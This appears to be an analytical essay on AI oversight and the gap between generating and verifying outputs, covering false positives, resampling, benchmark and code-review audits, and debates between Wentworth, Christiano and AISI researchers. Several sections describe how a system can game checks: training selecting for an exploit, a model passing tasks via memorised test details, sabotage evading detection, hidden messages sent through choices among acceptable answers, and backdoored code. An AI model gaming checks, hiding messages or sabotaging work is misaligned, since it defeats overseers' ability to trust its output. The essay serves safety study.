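Suppose a check passes every acceptable behaviour and 1% of unacceptable ones. If 100 of 1,000 proposed behaviours are acceptable, it passes those 100 and nine of the other 900, so 92% of the behaviours it passes are acceptable. If only one of the 1,000 is acceptable, it passes that one and about ten unacceptable ones, so only 9% of the behaviours it passes are acceptable.

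| Share of proposals that are acceptable | Share of accepted ones that are acceptable, if f = 1% | Largest f that would make this share 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 92% | 1 in 170 |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 1 in 1,900 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 1 in 19,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 1 in 19 million |

An overseer most needs a system's help where acceptable behaviours are rare, which is also where the check has to be most accurate. Even confirming that a check is this accurate is hard. By the 3/ε rule for clean tests, showing with 95% confidence that f is below one in 19 million requires testing the check on about 57 million unacceptable behaviours, and it has to reject them all.

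When the check is imperfect, it matters who wrote the list, because p depends on the system. It wouldn't matter if the 150 look-ups never went wrong. When the rules are random, about one list of 20 actions in 56 million is permitted. If a system guesses blindly and the check passes 1% of bad lists, about 560,000 bad lists pass for every good one. If half of a better system's lists are permitted, 99% of those that pass are good. The check is the same in both cases, so that 99% is due in large part to the system.

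An overseer can also combine checks. When a check accepts a behaviour, the odds that the behaviour is acceptable are multiplied by s/f, where s is the chance that the check accepts an acceptable behaviour and f is the chance that it accepts an unacceptable one. A check with s = 1 and f = 1% therefore multiplies the odds by 100. Passing four such checks would raise the odds from one to a million to 100 to one if the checks' mistakes were independent. But if the same tired reviewer does two of the checks, or two AI models that learned from the same text do one each, both checks will probably miss the same things.

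### Trying again until something passes

If a system can generate proposals with little computation, it can keep generating them until one passes the check. This raises the chance that some proposal passes, but not the chance that a passing proposal is acceptable.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this on short programming tasks from the HumanEval benchmark. They had language models write at least 200 solutions per task and checked them with the benchmark's own tests. They then used a much larger set of tests, HumanEval+, to find which of the passing solutions were really correct. Weaker models produced more solutions that passed the first tests and failed the second. For some of them, a solution that had passed was less likely to be correct than a single unchecked solution from GPT-4o, so these models could not match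 GPT-4o however many attempts they made.

Stroebl and colleagues also gave each correct solution a value of 1 and each wrong solution that was accepted a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8. When the penalty was above 0, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even with no penalty for making more attempts. When it was above 1, the best number was sometimes zero.

The formula shows why extra attempts can do harm. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with p = 1/2, and half are hard, with p = 1/1,000, and again let s = 1 and f = 1%. After ten attempts, the system has an accepted solution for nearly every easy task, and 99% of these are right. Almost all the solutions accepted after that are for hard tasks, where ten out of eleven accepted solutions are wrong. After 100 attempts, the system has an accepted solution for 67% of the hard tasks, but a correct one for only 6% of them.

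A similar pattern appears in mathematics. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared automatic marking with marking by hand and found that some solutions passed the automatic check but failed the manual one. The two methods' results differed however many solutions the models generated, and they differed more on harder benchmarks.

### Training a system against the check

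So far f has been a fixed number, but it depends on which unacceptable behaviours the system proposes. Suppose the overseer's copy of the rules leaves out one of the 150. When the rules are random, about 85 million lists of 20 obey the other 149, and about 10 million of these contain the pair that the missing rule forbids. Measured on random lists, the check looks very accurate, since it passes only about one bad list in 400 million. If the system picks at random from the lists that pass, its choice is acceptable 88% of the time. But a system that has a use for the forbidden pair can pick one of the 10 million every time, and repeating the check won't catch the violation.

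Training can produce such a system without anyone intending it, because developers reward whatever passes the check. In a simple model, 10% of a system's behaviours are acceptable at first, and these pass 90% of the time. One in a million exploits a flaw in the check and always passes. The rest are unacceptable and pass 1% of the time. In each round, the developers keep the behaviours that passed and train the system to produce them in the same proportions.

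| Rounds of training | Share that pass | Share that are acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10% |
| 2 | 90% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 93% | 73% |
| 150 | 99.9% | 1.4% |

Training works very well at first. But the exploit passes slightly more often than acceptable behaviour does, so the ratio of the exploit to acceptable behaviour grows by a factor of 1/0.9 each round, and the exploit becomes the more common of the two after about 110 rounds. A developer who watches only the pass rate would think the system was still improving.

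When an overseer only selects from finished proposals, rejecting some good ones does little harm, since the system can propose more. In training, rejecting good behaviours can allow the exploit to displace them. In this model, if acceptable behaviours always passed, the exploit would never become more common relative to them. Real training is more complicated because a system can also discover new exploits.

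In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) show this divergence in a real training run. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to write short fiction, using an AI judge that scored each story against a fixed list of criteria. The training score climbed steadily towards its maximum, but the model's win rate against its original version, as judged by a separate, stronger model, did not consistently improve.

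Their remedy is to keep changing the check. The judge, a frozen copy of the original model, compares pairs of stories instead of giving scores. It starts with one criterion and gains another every 100 steps, with the newest receiving half the total weight. With this method the model kept improving for more than 1,000 steps, and human readers preferred its stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. The changes give the model less time to learn the flaws of any one criterion, but they don't correct a flaw that affects every comparison, such as a bias toward a certain style.

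Motwani and colleagues could see the problem only because they had a second measure that was not used in training. An overseer can likewise keep a slower, more careful check out of training and apply it to a sample of outputs. But if developers keep adjusting the training until the results of that check look good, they are also selecting for behaviour that it wrongly passes.

### How large the gap is in practice

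Researchers have begun to measure the difference between finding and checking in language models, but they define it in different ways. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) compares how much work each takes, as complexity theorists do. It studies systems that answer questions by searching the web. For one question in the BrowseComp benchmark, the system must name a 1992 video game from a series whose first game appeared in a record book and whose fifth was the first with a Chinese dub. Finding the game may take dozens of searches, but a checker given a candidate can look up each condition directly.

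The table gives the average number of search-tool calls that three models made to find a candidate answer and to check one.

| Model | BrowseComp: find / check | BrowseComp-zh: find / check | GAIA: find / check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 75.3 / 18.0 | 48.3 / 9.0 | 17.4 / 10.6 |
| K2 | 27.8 / 11.2 | 38.2 / 6.3 | 6.2 / 5.8 |
| Qwen3-2507 | 32.4 / 11.3 | 18.8 / 9.7 | 9.7 / 7.9 |

Checking took fewer calls everywhere, by a factor that ranged from about six down to almost one. For GLM-4.5 the factor was 4.2 on BrowseComp but only 1.6 on GAIA, whose questions need less searching. These are constant factors on particular benchmarks, so they say nothing about how the gap grows with the size of the problem. (Zeng and colleagues give matrix multiplication as a task where checking costs about as much as solving. Freivalds' test shows that this isn't so if the checker accepts a small chance of error.)

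A check that takes little compute is useful only if it is accurate enough. On a random sample of 100 BrowseComp questions, GLM-4.5 scored 35.7% when it answered each question eight times and the most common answer counted. Another 24 answers raised the score to 40.8% and took about 560 more tool calls. Having the model check the first eight answers instead raised it to 45% and took only about 100 more calls. A better check could raise the score further, since at least one of 32 answers was right on 67% of the questions.

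Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, study this second kind of shortfall. They define the gap as the share of questions where at least one of K answers is right, minus the share where the selected answer is right. A large gap in this sense is bad for an overseer, because it means the check often fails to select a right answer when there is one.

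Weaver is a method for combining the verdicts of unreliable judges. It gives more weight to the more accurate judges, which it identifies mainly from how often the judges agree. To test it, researchers had Llama 3.3 70B, a model released in 2024, give 100 answers to each question in four benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge. Then 33 other models, none of them reliable, judged every answer.

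A simplified case shows how agreement between judges can reveal their accuracy. Suppose half of all answers are right, and three judges make mistakes independently, each as accurate on right answers as on wrong ones. If two judges are right with probabilities a and b, they agree with probability (1 + (2a − 1)(2b − 1))/2. Say the first and second judges agree 74% of the time, the first and third 58%, and the second and third 56%. The products (2a − 1)(2b − 1) are then 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives 0.64, which is the square of 2a − 1 for the first judge. So 2a − 1 is 0.8, and the first judge is right 90% of the time. The same method gives 80% for the second judge and 60% for the third. This calculation needs no marked answers, although Weaver does use a small marked sample to estimate what share of answers are right.

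| How the final answer is chosen | Average score on the four benchmarks |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Most common of 100 answers | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect check | 91.9% |

Weaver closed most of the gap, but the calculation depends on the judges making mistakes independently. If two judges tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement makes both look more accurate than they are. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that each added judge helped less, partly because the judges shared biases on hard questions. Weaver also did poorly on AIMO 2024, a set of difficult mathematics problems where few of the 100 answers were right. The formula predicts this poor performance when p is small.

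The checking also took more computation than the writing, since each answer took one model to write and more than 30 model calls to judge. Saad-Falcon and colleagues then trained a model of 400 million parameters to imitate Weaver's verdicts. It kept about 98% of Weaver's performance and used about 97% less computation for each set of 100 answers.

Whether a model can judge its own work seems to depend on the task and on how it is asked. On every benchmark in the Weaver experiments, having the model verify its own answers scored within one percentage point of taking its first answer. Motwani and colleagues got a better result with fiction by having a model write several stories, compare every pair, and choose the one that won most often. The chosen story beat a single attempt more than half the time even with two stories to choose from, and the advantage grew with more stories and with a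 larger model. However, another language model, GPT-5.2, judged whether the chosen story was better than the single attempt, so the result may partly reflect preferences that language models share.

### Formal proofs and the statements they prove

Proof checkers, software tests and human reviewers already check a great deal of AI output, and they go wrong in different ways.

| Check | How something bad can pass | How something good can fail |
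|---|---|---|
| Proof in Lean | The formal statement isn't the intended one | Nobody has translated the proof into Lean |
| Software tests | The tests miss the case that goes wrong | The tests demand details the task never mentioned |
| Human review | The reviewer approves without reading closely | The reviewer misunderstands the work |

Lean, the proof language behind the check of the Riemann hypothesis proof, accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones. For the formal statement, f is close to zero, so it hardly matters how rare correct proofs are or how many failed attempts preceded this one. Checking can also take less time than searching. OpenAI said in September 2026 that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped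 researchers* reports that, according to the company, the model took about 88 hours to develop the solution, and formalising and verifying it took another 17.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. About 42% of the main results have a Lean formalisation, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

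The reader depends on people to check the other 58%, and they had not checked everything. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative who told Retraction Watch that about half of the results went out without full verification. Within a day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two, and revised 14 more. These 17 are about 2% of the release, but they include only the manuscripts in which OpenAI had found problems by then. A full formalisation of the invalid argument would have exposed the error, because Lean would have rejected the step with the wrong sign.

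The number of attempts matters a lot for the results without Lean proofs. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model solved 300 of the 4,000 problems and wrote convincing but wrong proofs for the other 3,700. If reviewers accepted 2% of the wrong proofs, or 74, about a fifth of all accepted results would be wrong. When OpenAI released ten earlier proofs in August, Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, pointed out that it hadn't said how many problems it had tried without success. The October release did include figures on attempts, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*.

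Expert review is slow, and AI review is hard to interpret. 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026) recounts an article by Melissa Lee. In it, a senior colleague of hers tried to read a manuscript on a problem he knew well and found it so unclear that he would have rejected it for a journal. When Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the headline results, it labelled the result a serious hallucination. We can't tell how much to trust that verdict without knowing how often the model rejects correct proofs.

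A different problem with a Lean proof is that the formal statement may not mean what people think it means. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. Suppose someone uses these numbers to formalise "the plan stays within budget" as "the budget minus the cost is at least zero". That statement is true of every plan, however expensive, so Lean would accept a proof of it, but the proof wouldn't show that the plan stays within budget.

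Quartz (2026) reported that the Lean files for the ten August proofs contain no "sorry", the marker for a step that still lacks a proof. This rules out unfinished proofs, but a file could still assume too much in its axioms or prove the wrong theorem. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* states that the company helped to formalise the proofs and takes responsibility for their correctness. The organisation that made the claims therefore also helped to produce the formal statements. For the Riemann hypothesis, by contrast, members of the Lean community compared the theorem with the accepted statement. This comparison is much easier for a famous conjecture than for a specialised result whose statement depends on dozens of new definitions.

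Outside mathematicians could do the same for the October results. But International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that the panel of mathematicians OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the findings. A statement is usually far shorter than its proof, so checking the statement is a reasonable use of an expert's time. This check matters most when the same AI system writes both, because a system that can't prove the intended theorem may be able to prove a similar-looking one.

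### Software tests

Test suites make both kinds of mistake, and OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks show how often. Each task comes from the history of a real software project. An AI system has to change the code so that it passes tests the system can't see.

*SWE-bench Verified* contains 500 tasks that experts had already screened for unfair tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 of these tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required particular implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the task description never mentioned. One set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name the task never mentioned.

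The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because a strong model often failed them. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500 in the benchmark. Because of this selection, the audit mainly measured how often tests reject good solutions. A test that accepts wrong solutions makes a task look easy, so the audit probably left such tasks out.

Tests that reject good solutions also reward systems for knowing the tests. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task description didn't clearly ask for. The model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes.

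OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited that too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents reviewed the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final decisions, confirming that 200 were broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Engineers also reviewed the 286 tasks, with five engineers per task, and judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). OpenAI then withdrew its recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the full set, found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable.

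The audit of SWE-bench Pro also looked for tests that let incomplete solutions pass. The agents found this to be the main problem in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks, and the engineers in 9.4%. These percentages measure how many tasks have such tests, so they are not values of f, which depends on how often a system's wrong solutions pass. A system trained on such tests could pass them with wrong solutions far more often than one that had never encountered them.

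The reported scores suggest that some systems pass for the wrong reasons. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. By the engineers' count, about 25% of the tasks were broken in ways other than weak tests, such as a misleading description or tests that reject correct solutions. Since 80.3% and 25% total more than 100%, the best model must have passed some of these broken tasks, amounting to at least about 5% of the benchmark. It may have guessed what the tests required or already had that information. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

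### Human review

People can notice problems that no test covers, but their attention doesn't grow with the amount of work they have to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026, and 196,212 *pull requests*, proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before they take effect. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling each engineer's output with AI within a year.

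By April 2026, AI had written about 90% of the pull requests. There were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A person's written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

People did more reviewing in total, but not enough to keep up with the number of changes. If the 89% also describes early 2025, the number of changes that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. Both before and after, a person approved about half of all pull requests without comment. Some of those reviewers may have read the code carefully, but a reviewer who approves everything unread has s = 1 and f = 1, so their approval does not change the odds.

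He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that reversed an earlier one fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change took effect, its author was no more likely to propose a bug fix than a new feature in the same project. They caution that these measures miss many defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. The study also covers only one company, which has unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new projects.

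If 95% of changes are sound, then 95% of accepted changes are sound even if nobody checks anything. By the formula, a reviewer who catches 60% of the bad ones raises this only to about 98%. A company could therefore lose most of its human review with little change in its statistics, as long as the system usually writes sound code. The missing review would matter much more if the system began to insert flaws on purpose or took on work where sound solutions are rare.

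The evidence from open-source projects is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations that develop AI or use it heavily. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with traces of AI, but this difference disappeared after weighting by contributor. The review rate was below 30% for contributors the paper calls fleet operators, but it had been only about 50% for them in early 2024, before such tools were in use. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by people together with AI closed without any explicit review. Those from contributors with little ownership of the code were approved faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members.

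Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) present an economic model of this shortage in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. In the model, the cost of having AI do a task keeps falling, while the cost of checking the result depends on human time and experience. It therefore becomes profitable for firms to use unchecked work. Having other AI systems check it can create false confidence, because the systems share blind spots. The model is theoretical and not based on measurements, but the company in He and colleagues' study did respond to the shortage by handing much of the checking to AI. Late in the study, it also began accepting some changes after only an AI review.

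## Whether oversight can rest on the gap

The software company that accepts some changes after only an AI review assumes that people, with help from AI systems, can judge work they couldn't have produced. AI safety researchers have argued for years about whether this assumption holds for much more capable systems. The case that it does requires four premises.

1. The tasks that matter are easier to check than to do.
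2. The overseer has a rule to check by.
3. The check covers permission as well as success.
4. The overseer can safely use whatever passes.

The first three hold in the running example because we built it that way. Software, business plans and research don't come with a list of written rules like the example's 150.

### Judging what you couldn't make

In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk he gave while leading alignment research at OpenAI, Leike (2023) said that, as a general principle, evaluation is easier than generation. Besides NP, he cited spectators, who can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and shoppers, who can tell which smartphone they prefer without being able to build one. He allowed for some exceptions, mainly in cryptography.

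His main example is a large program written by a language model. People are bad at finding bugs in such programs. But if a second model flags a particular line and an input that supposedly makes it fail, a programmer can try that input and look at the line.

Leike extends this into a series of levels. People can reliably evaluate level-one tasks alone. They can evaluate level-two tasks with an assistant trained only on level-one tasks, and level-three tasks with an assistant trained on level-two tasks. The large program is a level-two task, because a person can judge each bug report. An audience member compared the levels to the polynomial hierarchy, where each level adds one more "there exists" or "for every". Leike said the hard part is knowing which level a task is on. A system might detect that a task is beyond what its overseers can evaluate, and then act without constraint.

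In 2022, the alignment researcher John Wentworth gave a counterexample to the general principle that checking is easier than finding. It is trivial to write a program that halts, such as one that prints a word and stops. But no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts, so checking is impossible in general. Wentworth thinks people believe that checking is easier because they have in mind problems in NP, which contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check.

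Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of debate, replied that an overseer only has to judge the program that the system submits, not every possible program, and can reject any program it can't judge. If the system submits a program that searches for a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic and halts if it finds one, the overseer can ask for a different program. Christiano compared this to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. If the pile is 6.0000001 inches tall, measuring it takes very precise equipment, but we can ask for a taller pile.

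The halting example is also harmless because the overseer can easily find an acceptable behaviour and use it instead of the system's proposal. The worrying tasks are those where the overseer can neither find nor recognise an acceptable behaviour. Wentworth's example doesn't show that any important task is like this, but the existence of NP doesn't rule it out.

An overseer that accepts only proposals that are easy to check will reject some good ones, just as strict tests reject some safe programs. A system that may propose only what it can justify might also do worse than a competitor's system without that limit.

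Wentworth's main worry is a system that looks for proposals that seem easy to check but aren't. The overseer's method then has to work on anything the system might submit, which brings back the "for every" condition. He argued that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem. If missing one meant a death sentence, he said, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano answered that if errors in papers carried the same penalty, nobody would feel competent to write papers either. He thinks a meaningful chance of catching cheating is enough for delegating work to AI systems.

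Whether that is enough depends on how often the system needs to cheat. Suppose the overseer has a 30% chance of detecting each act of sabotage, independently of the others. A plan that needs ten such acts has only about a 3% chance of escaping detection, while a plan that needs one has a 70% chance.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, is concerned with the second kind of plan. He argued in 2022 that no single output of an advanced AI system could be both powerful enough to make the world safe and simple enough for people to check before using it. In his view, people can't foresee all the consequences of a plan from a system that understands the subject much better than they do. Christiano disagreed that checking is so hard, and expects weaker AI systems to have transformed research by the time anyone has to judge such a plan.

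Wentworth and Christiano also disagreed about what evidence could settle the matter. Christiano asked for an example of software with a security flaw that is hard to confirm even after someone points it out. He had looked at entries to the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and thought laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once they knew where to look. Wentworth replied that people would mostly fail to notice such examples even if they were common, because they are by definition hard to confirm. He cited juries, which he considers very unreliable even though each side's lawyers can explain the flaws in the other side's case.

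Christiano answered that difficulty comes in degrees. Researchers can look for flaws that take one hour to confirm, then ten, then a hundred, and see how common they are. In software, they can settle any remaining dispute by carrying out the attack. This makes the disagreement partly testable, and the contest entries give Christiano some support. But those entries are flaws that somebody knew about and could point to, unlike the flaw in an obfuscated argument. Researchers also can't settle a dispute about a plan's effects over ten years by running a quick attack.

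### Choosing a refrigerator

In 2024 Wentworth gave a different kind of example, in which a shopper wants the refrigerator that best fits their long-term values. Nobody can write a formula that only that refrigerator satisfies. Even a perfect simulation of the shopper wouldn't provide one, because neither what people say they want nor what they choose is the same as what they value in the long term. A formal proof that one refrigerator is best wouldn't help either, since the shopper couldn't tell whether its assumptions about their values were correct.

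One reader objected that the difficulty of choosing a refrigerator has nothing to do with complexity classes. If somebody could write a quick function that scores refrigerators, choosing among 500 models would take 500 evaluations, and the problem would be in P. The shopper has enough computing power but lacks the function. The objection is right, but it doesn't help the overseer, because every theorem about the gap starts from a relation R(x, y), which a faster computer doesn't supply.

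The shopper could settle for criteria that are easier to check, such as whether a refrigerator fits in the kitchen, keeps food cold and costs less than £600. Wentworth thinks that lists like this usually leave out something important. He claims that if he closely studied almost any object in his house, he would find that it made his life worse in some way he hadn't noticed and would have paid to avoid. Companies have little reason to fix flaws that buyers don't notice.

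A commenter who shares Christiano's view replied that Wentworth was attacking a different claim. Wentworth's examples suggest that checking is hard, but Christiano claims that checking is easier than making. A shopper who overlooks a noisy compressor would still do much worse by trying to build a refrigerator. Wentworth answered that a single property people can't check is enough to defeat oversight of a dangerous system, if their survival depends on that property.

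Both arguments are sound, but the alternative to relying on an imperfect check is different in each. A refrigerator buyer would have to build a refrigerator or do without, and either is usually worse than putting up with some noise. For a system that could cause a catastrophe, the alternative is to wait, and a check that is merely easier than building the system may not be good enough to justify going ahead.

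Some flaws also take a long time to appear. Another commenter listed inventions that seemed good until people had developed and sold them, including hydrogenated vegetable oil and supersonic passenger aircraft. More computing power speeds up this kind of check only if somebody already has an accurate model of the product's effects.

The overseer and the system might instead discuss each option until they agree on how good it is. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) calculates how long this could take. Its model has N agents, some human and some AI, and M objectives. Each objective gives a value between 0 and 1 to each of at most D possible states of the world. The agents start with different beliefs about how likely each state is, and they exchange messages that reveal what they know. They agree on an objective if, with probability above 1 − δ, their estimates of its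 value differ by at most ε.

Leaving out a constant factor, Nayebi proves that the agents can agree on all the objectives after

MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)

messages. For one person, one AI system and one objective, this is about D + 1/(ε²δ²).

If ε and δ are both 10%, the second term is 10,000, but the first can be far larger. If 60 yes-or-no facts describe the state of the world, D is 2⁶⁰, and exchanging that many messages would take about 36 years at a billion per second. Scott Aaronson had shown earlier that two agents who start with the same beliefs need only about 1/(δε²) messages, or 1,000 here, however many states there are. Nearly all of the messages are therefore needed because the agents start with different beliefs. Going from two agents to ten also multiplies the second term by 78,125, and going from one objective to ten multiplies it by 1,000.

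These results apply to perfectly rational, cooperative agents with unlimited computing power. When computing power is limited and messages are noisy, Nayebi finds further exponential slowdowns. A lower bound also shows that no method avoids the overhead when the number of tasks or agents is exponential.

The formula gives a number of messages that is enough for agreement, but fewer might be enough. An overseer also needs less than this kind of agreement, since it only has to accept or reject one proposal. Agreement doesn't guarantee that the proposal is good, because two agents can agree on a wrong value. The result is more relevant to the hope that AI systems could learn everything people care about by talking to them. It suggests that this would be easier with few objectives and a lot of shared background knowledge.

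### Code that works and code with no hidden flaw

An overseer may have a clear rule for success and only a vague one for harm. Anyone can tell within a minute of sitting in a chair whether it is comfortable. But Wentworth describes a desk whose chair and screen made him hold his neck at an awkward angle. He didn't notice at the time, and when his neck hurt later, he had to work out why.

Software has the same problem. Suppose a customer orders a login page. They can test whether it works in a minute by entering the right password and a few wrong ones. But they also need to know that no input lets a stranger in. This is a claim about every possible input, so in the worst case checking it is as hard as certifying a whole system. The page may therefore pass the goal test even though nobody can tell whether it is permitted.

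Wentworth argued that writing secure software is easier than verifying that someone else's is secure. When we write a program, we can stick to methods we understand, whereas a reviewer has to assess whatever code they are given. The reviewer can send back code that is too confusing to follow. Code that the reviewer wrongly thinks they understand is more dangerous, and training a system to pass reviews can reward it for producing such code.

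Christiano accepted that checking arbitrary software for security is much harder than writing secure software. He explained that an attacker can put all their effort into hiding one flaw, while the defender has to look everywhere. His solution is to use the gap a second time. One AI system writes the code, another looks for flaws, and a person confirms any flaw it reports. This makes the person's task easy, but the method's success depends on how well the second system searches.

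Leike proposed a way to measure whether AI help makes evaluators better at finding flaws. Researchers take a model's answer to a real question and insert a subtle flaw into a copy. They show each evaluator either the original or the flawed copy, with or without AI help, and record how often evaluators find the flaw. This works even if nobody knows the perfect answer, because the researchers know what they changed. In an earlier experiment, people found more flaws in summaries when they could read critiques written by a language model. This was true whether the summaries were written by a model, written by people, or deliberately flawed by people.

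The discussion after the talk exposed some weaknesses in this method. The flaws that people planted may not have been hard to find. An AI assistant might also notice that somebody has altered the text, without understanding what is wrong with it, especially if a similar model made the alteration. And sometimes the only way to confirm a bug is to run a complicated test, which may have bugs of its own, so the person needs another assistant to check it.

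### When many answers pass

Even if the overseer has a good rule that covers both success and permission, the system still chooses which acceptable answer to give. This creates the exploitable search problem, which AISI's alignment team analyses in *Unexploitable search* (2025).

One of the team's examples is an AI system that advises researchers on which experiments to run next. Each piece of advice is sound, but the system never mentions what the researchers have overlooked. A reader objected that the best answer would mention it, so a good enough comparison between answers would expose the system. The reader thought a better example was an answer that gets the highest possible score but contains a subtle security flaw. The team replied that it may be hard to find an explanation of the problem that humans would recognise, and that harm can build up over many steps that each look fine.

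The team considers two ways a system might use its freedom of choice. It might pursue a secret goal by always choosing the permitted answer that serves this goal best. Or it might send hidden messages through its choices, for example to another copy of itself. In the running example with random rules, about 75 million lists of 20 actions are permitted, so each choice can carry about 26 bits. A thousand choices could carry more than three kilobytes, or roughly a page of text. If a system can't send much information through its choices, it will also have difficulty using them to pursue a secret goal.

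A system that picked at random from all the acceptable answers couldn't pursue a secret goal or send messages this way. But it is hard to make a system choose at random. Developers can reward it for varying its output, but it may vary only unimportant details, such as the names of variables in a program. They could also apply a random hash function to each answer and accept only answers whose hash is k zeros. With 75 million lists and k = 26, about one list would remain, and the system couldn't predict which. However, only about one answer in 2ᵏ passes, and a long program may leave thousands of bits open to choice. Even for k = 1,000, a system would have to try around 10³⁰¹ answers.

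The team therefore proposes a game between two AI systems, Alice and Bob.

1. Bob chooses a classifier that labels some outputs "evil", and keeps it secret from Alice.
2. Alice chooses an output.
3. If the classifier doesn't label Alice's output evil, Alice wins.
4. If it does, Bob wins if he can produce an output that scores about as well and that the classifier doesn't label evil. Otherwise Alice wins.

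Suppose there are four equally good lists. Bob's best classifier labels three of them evil, and Alice wins only if she picks the fourth. If she always picks the same list, Bob can label it evil every time and win by producing another one. If she picks at random, she wins at least a quarter of the time whatever Bob does. At equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing strategy, Bob leaves a random list unlabelled and Alice chooses at random from all four. Bob can label a list "evil" without knowing what Alice's secret goal might be.

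To argue that random choice is safe, the team assumes that every bad output has a good one nearby with a similar score. This would hold if every bad program were a good program with a small, removable flaw. The team concludes that at least half of Alice's random choices would then be good, but this follows only if each bad output has its own good neighbour. If there are 1,000 ways to put a flaw into one good program, all the flawed versions have the same good neighbour, and a random choice among the 1,001 programs is good only 0.1% of the time.

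Finding a random acceptable output can take far too much computation, so the team suggests limiting Bob to classifiers defined by a short text prompt. A language model calculates how likely Alice's output is with and without Bob's prompt, and the classifier labels the output evil if the prompt makes it less likely. Few prompts describe an arbitrary renaming of variables, so Alice would gain little by varying the names.

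A commenter objected that this game could reward bad outputs half the time. Suppose Bob has a classifier that detects programs with a backdoor. He can presumably also use the opposite classifier, which labels programs without a backdoor as evil. If Alice always writes clean programs, Bob chooses the opposite classifier and wins by producing an equally high-scoring program with a backdoor. If those are Bob's only two classifiers, Alice's best strategy is to include a backdoor half the time, even if she would otherwise never include one.

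The team replied that Bob would usually prefer more specific classifiers that accept fewer outputs, and that most of those classifiers would have nothing to do with safety. It also expects that an output can't serve many harmful goals at once without scoring visibly worse. The team thinks the game might stop Alice from pursuing one harmful goal consistently. But making every kind of harmful output rare would require a very strong assumption about the classifiers, and the team doubts that assumption would hold for backdoors in code.

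The commenter preferred to penalise a system for actions that a person would find very unlikely. In this method, a person takes over at random points in a task and continues as well and as safely as they can. Developers train a model to imitate these continuations, then penalise the AI system for departing from the model's predictions. This directly discourages strange choices, but it may limit the system to what people can do, and people have to keep supplying examples. Neither side had results showing which method works better. The team suggested testing the game on a model that had learned to write vulnerable code, to see how quickly the vulnerabilities became less common.

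### Research on alignment

Leike hopes AI systems will solve alignment problems that people can't solve in time, and claims that alignment research is also easier to evaluate than to produce. With level-two evaluation, people could accept any research that has no flaws they would recognise if somebody pointed them out.

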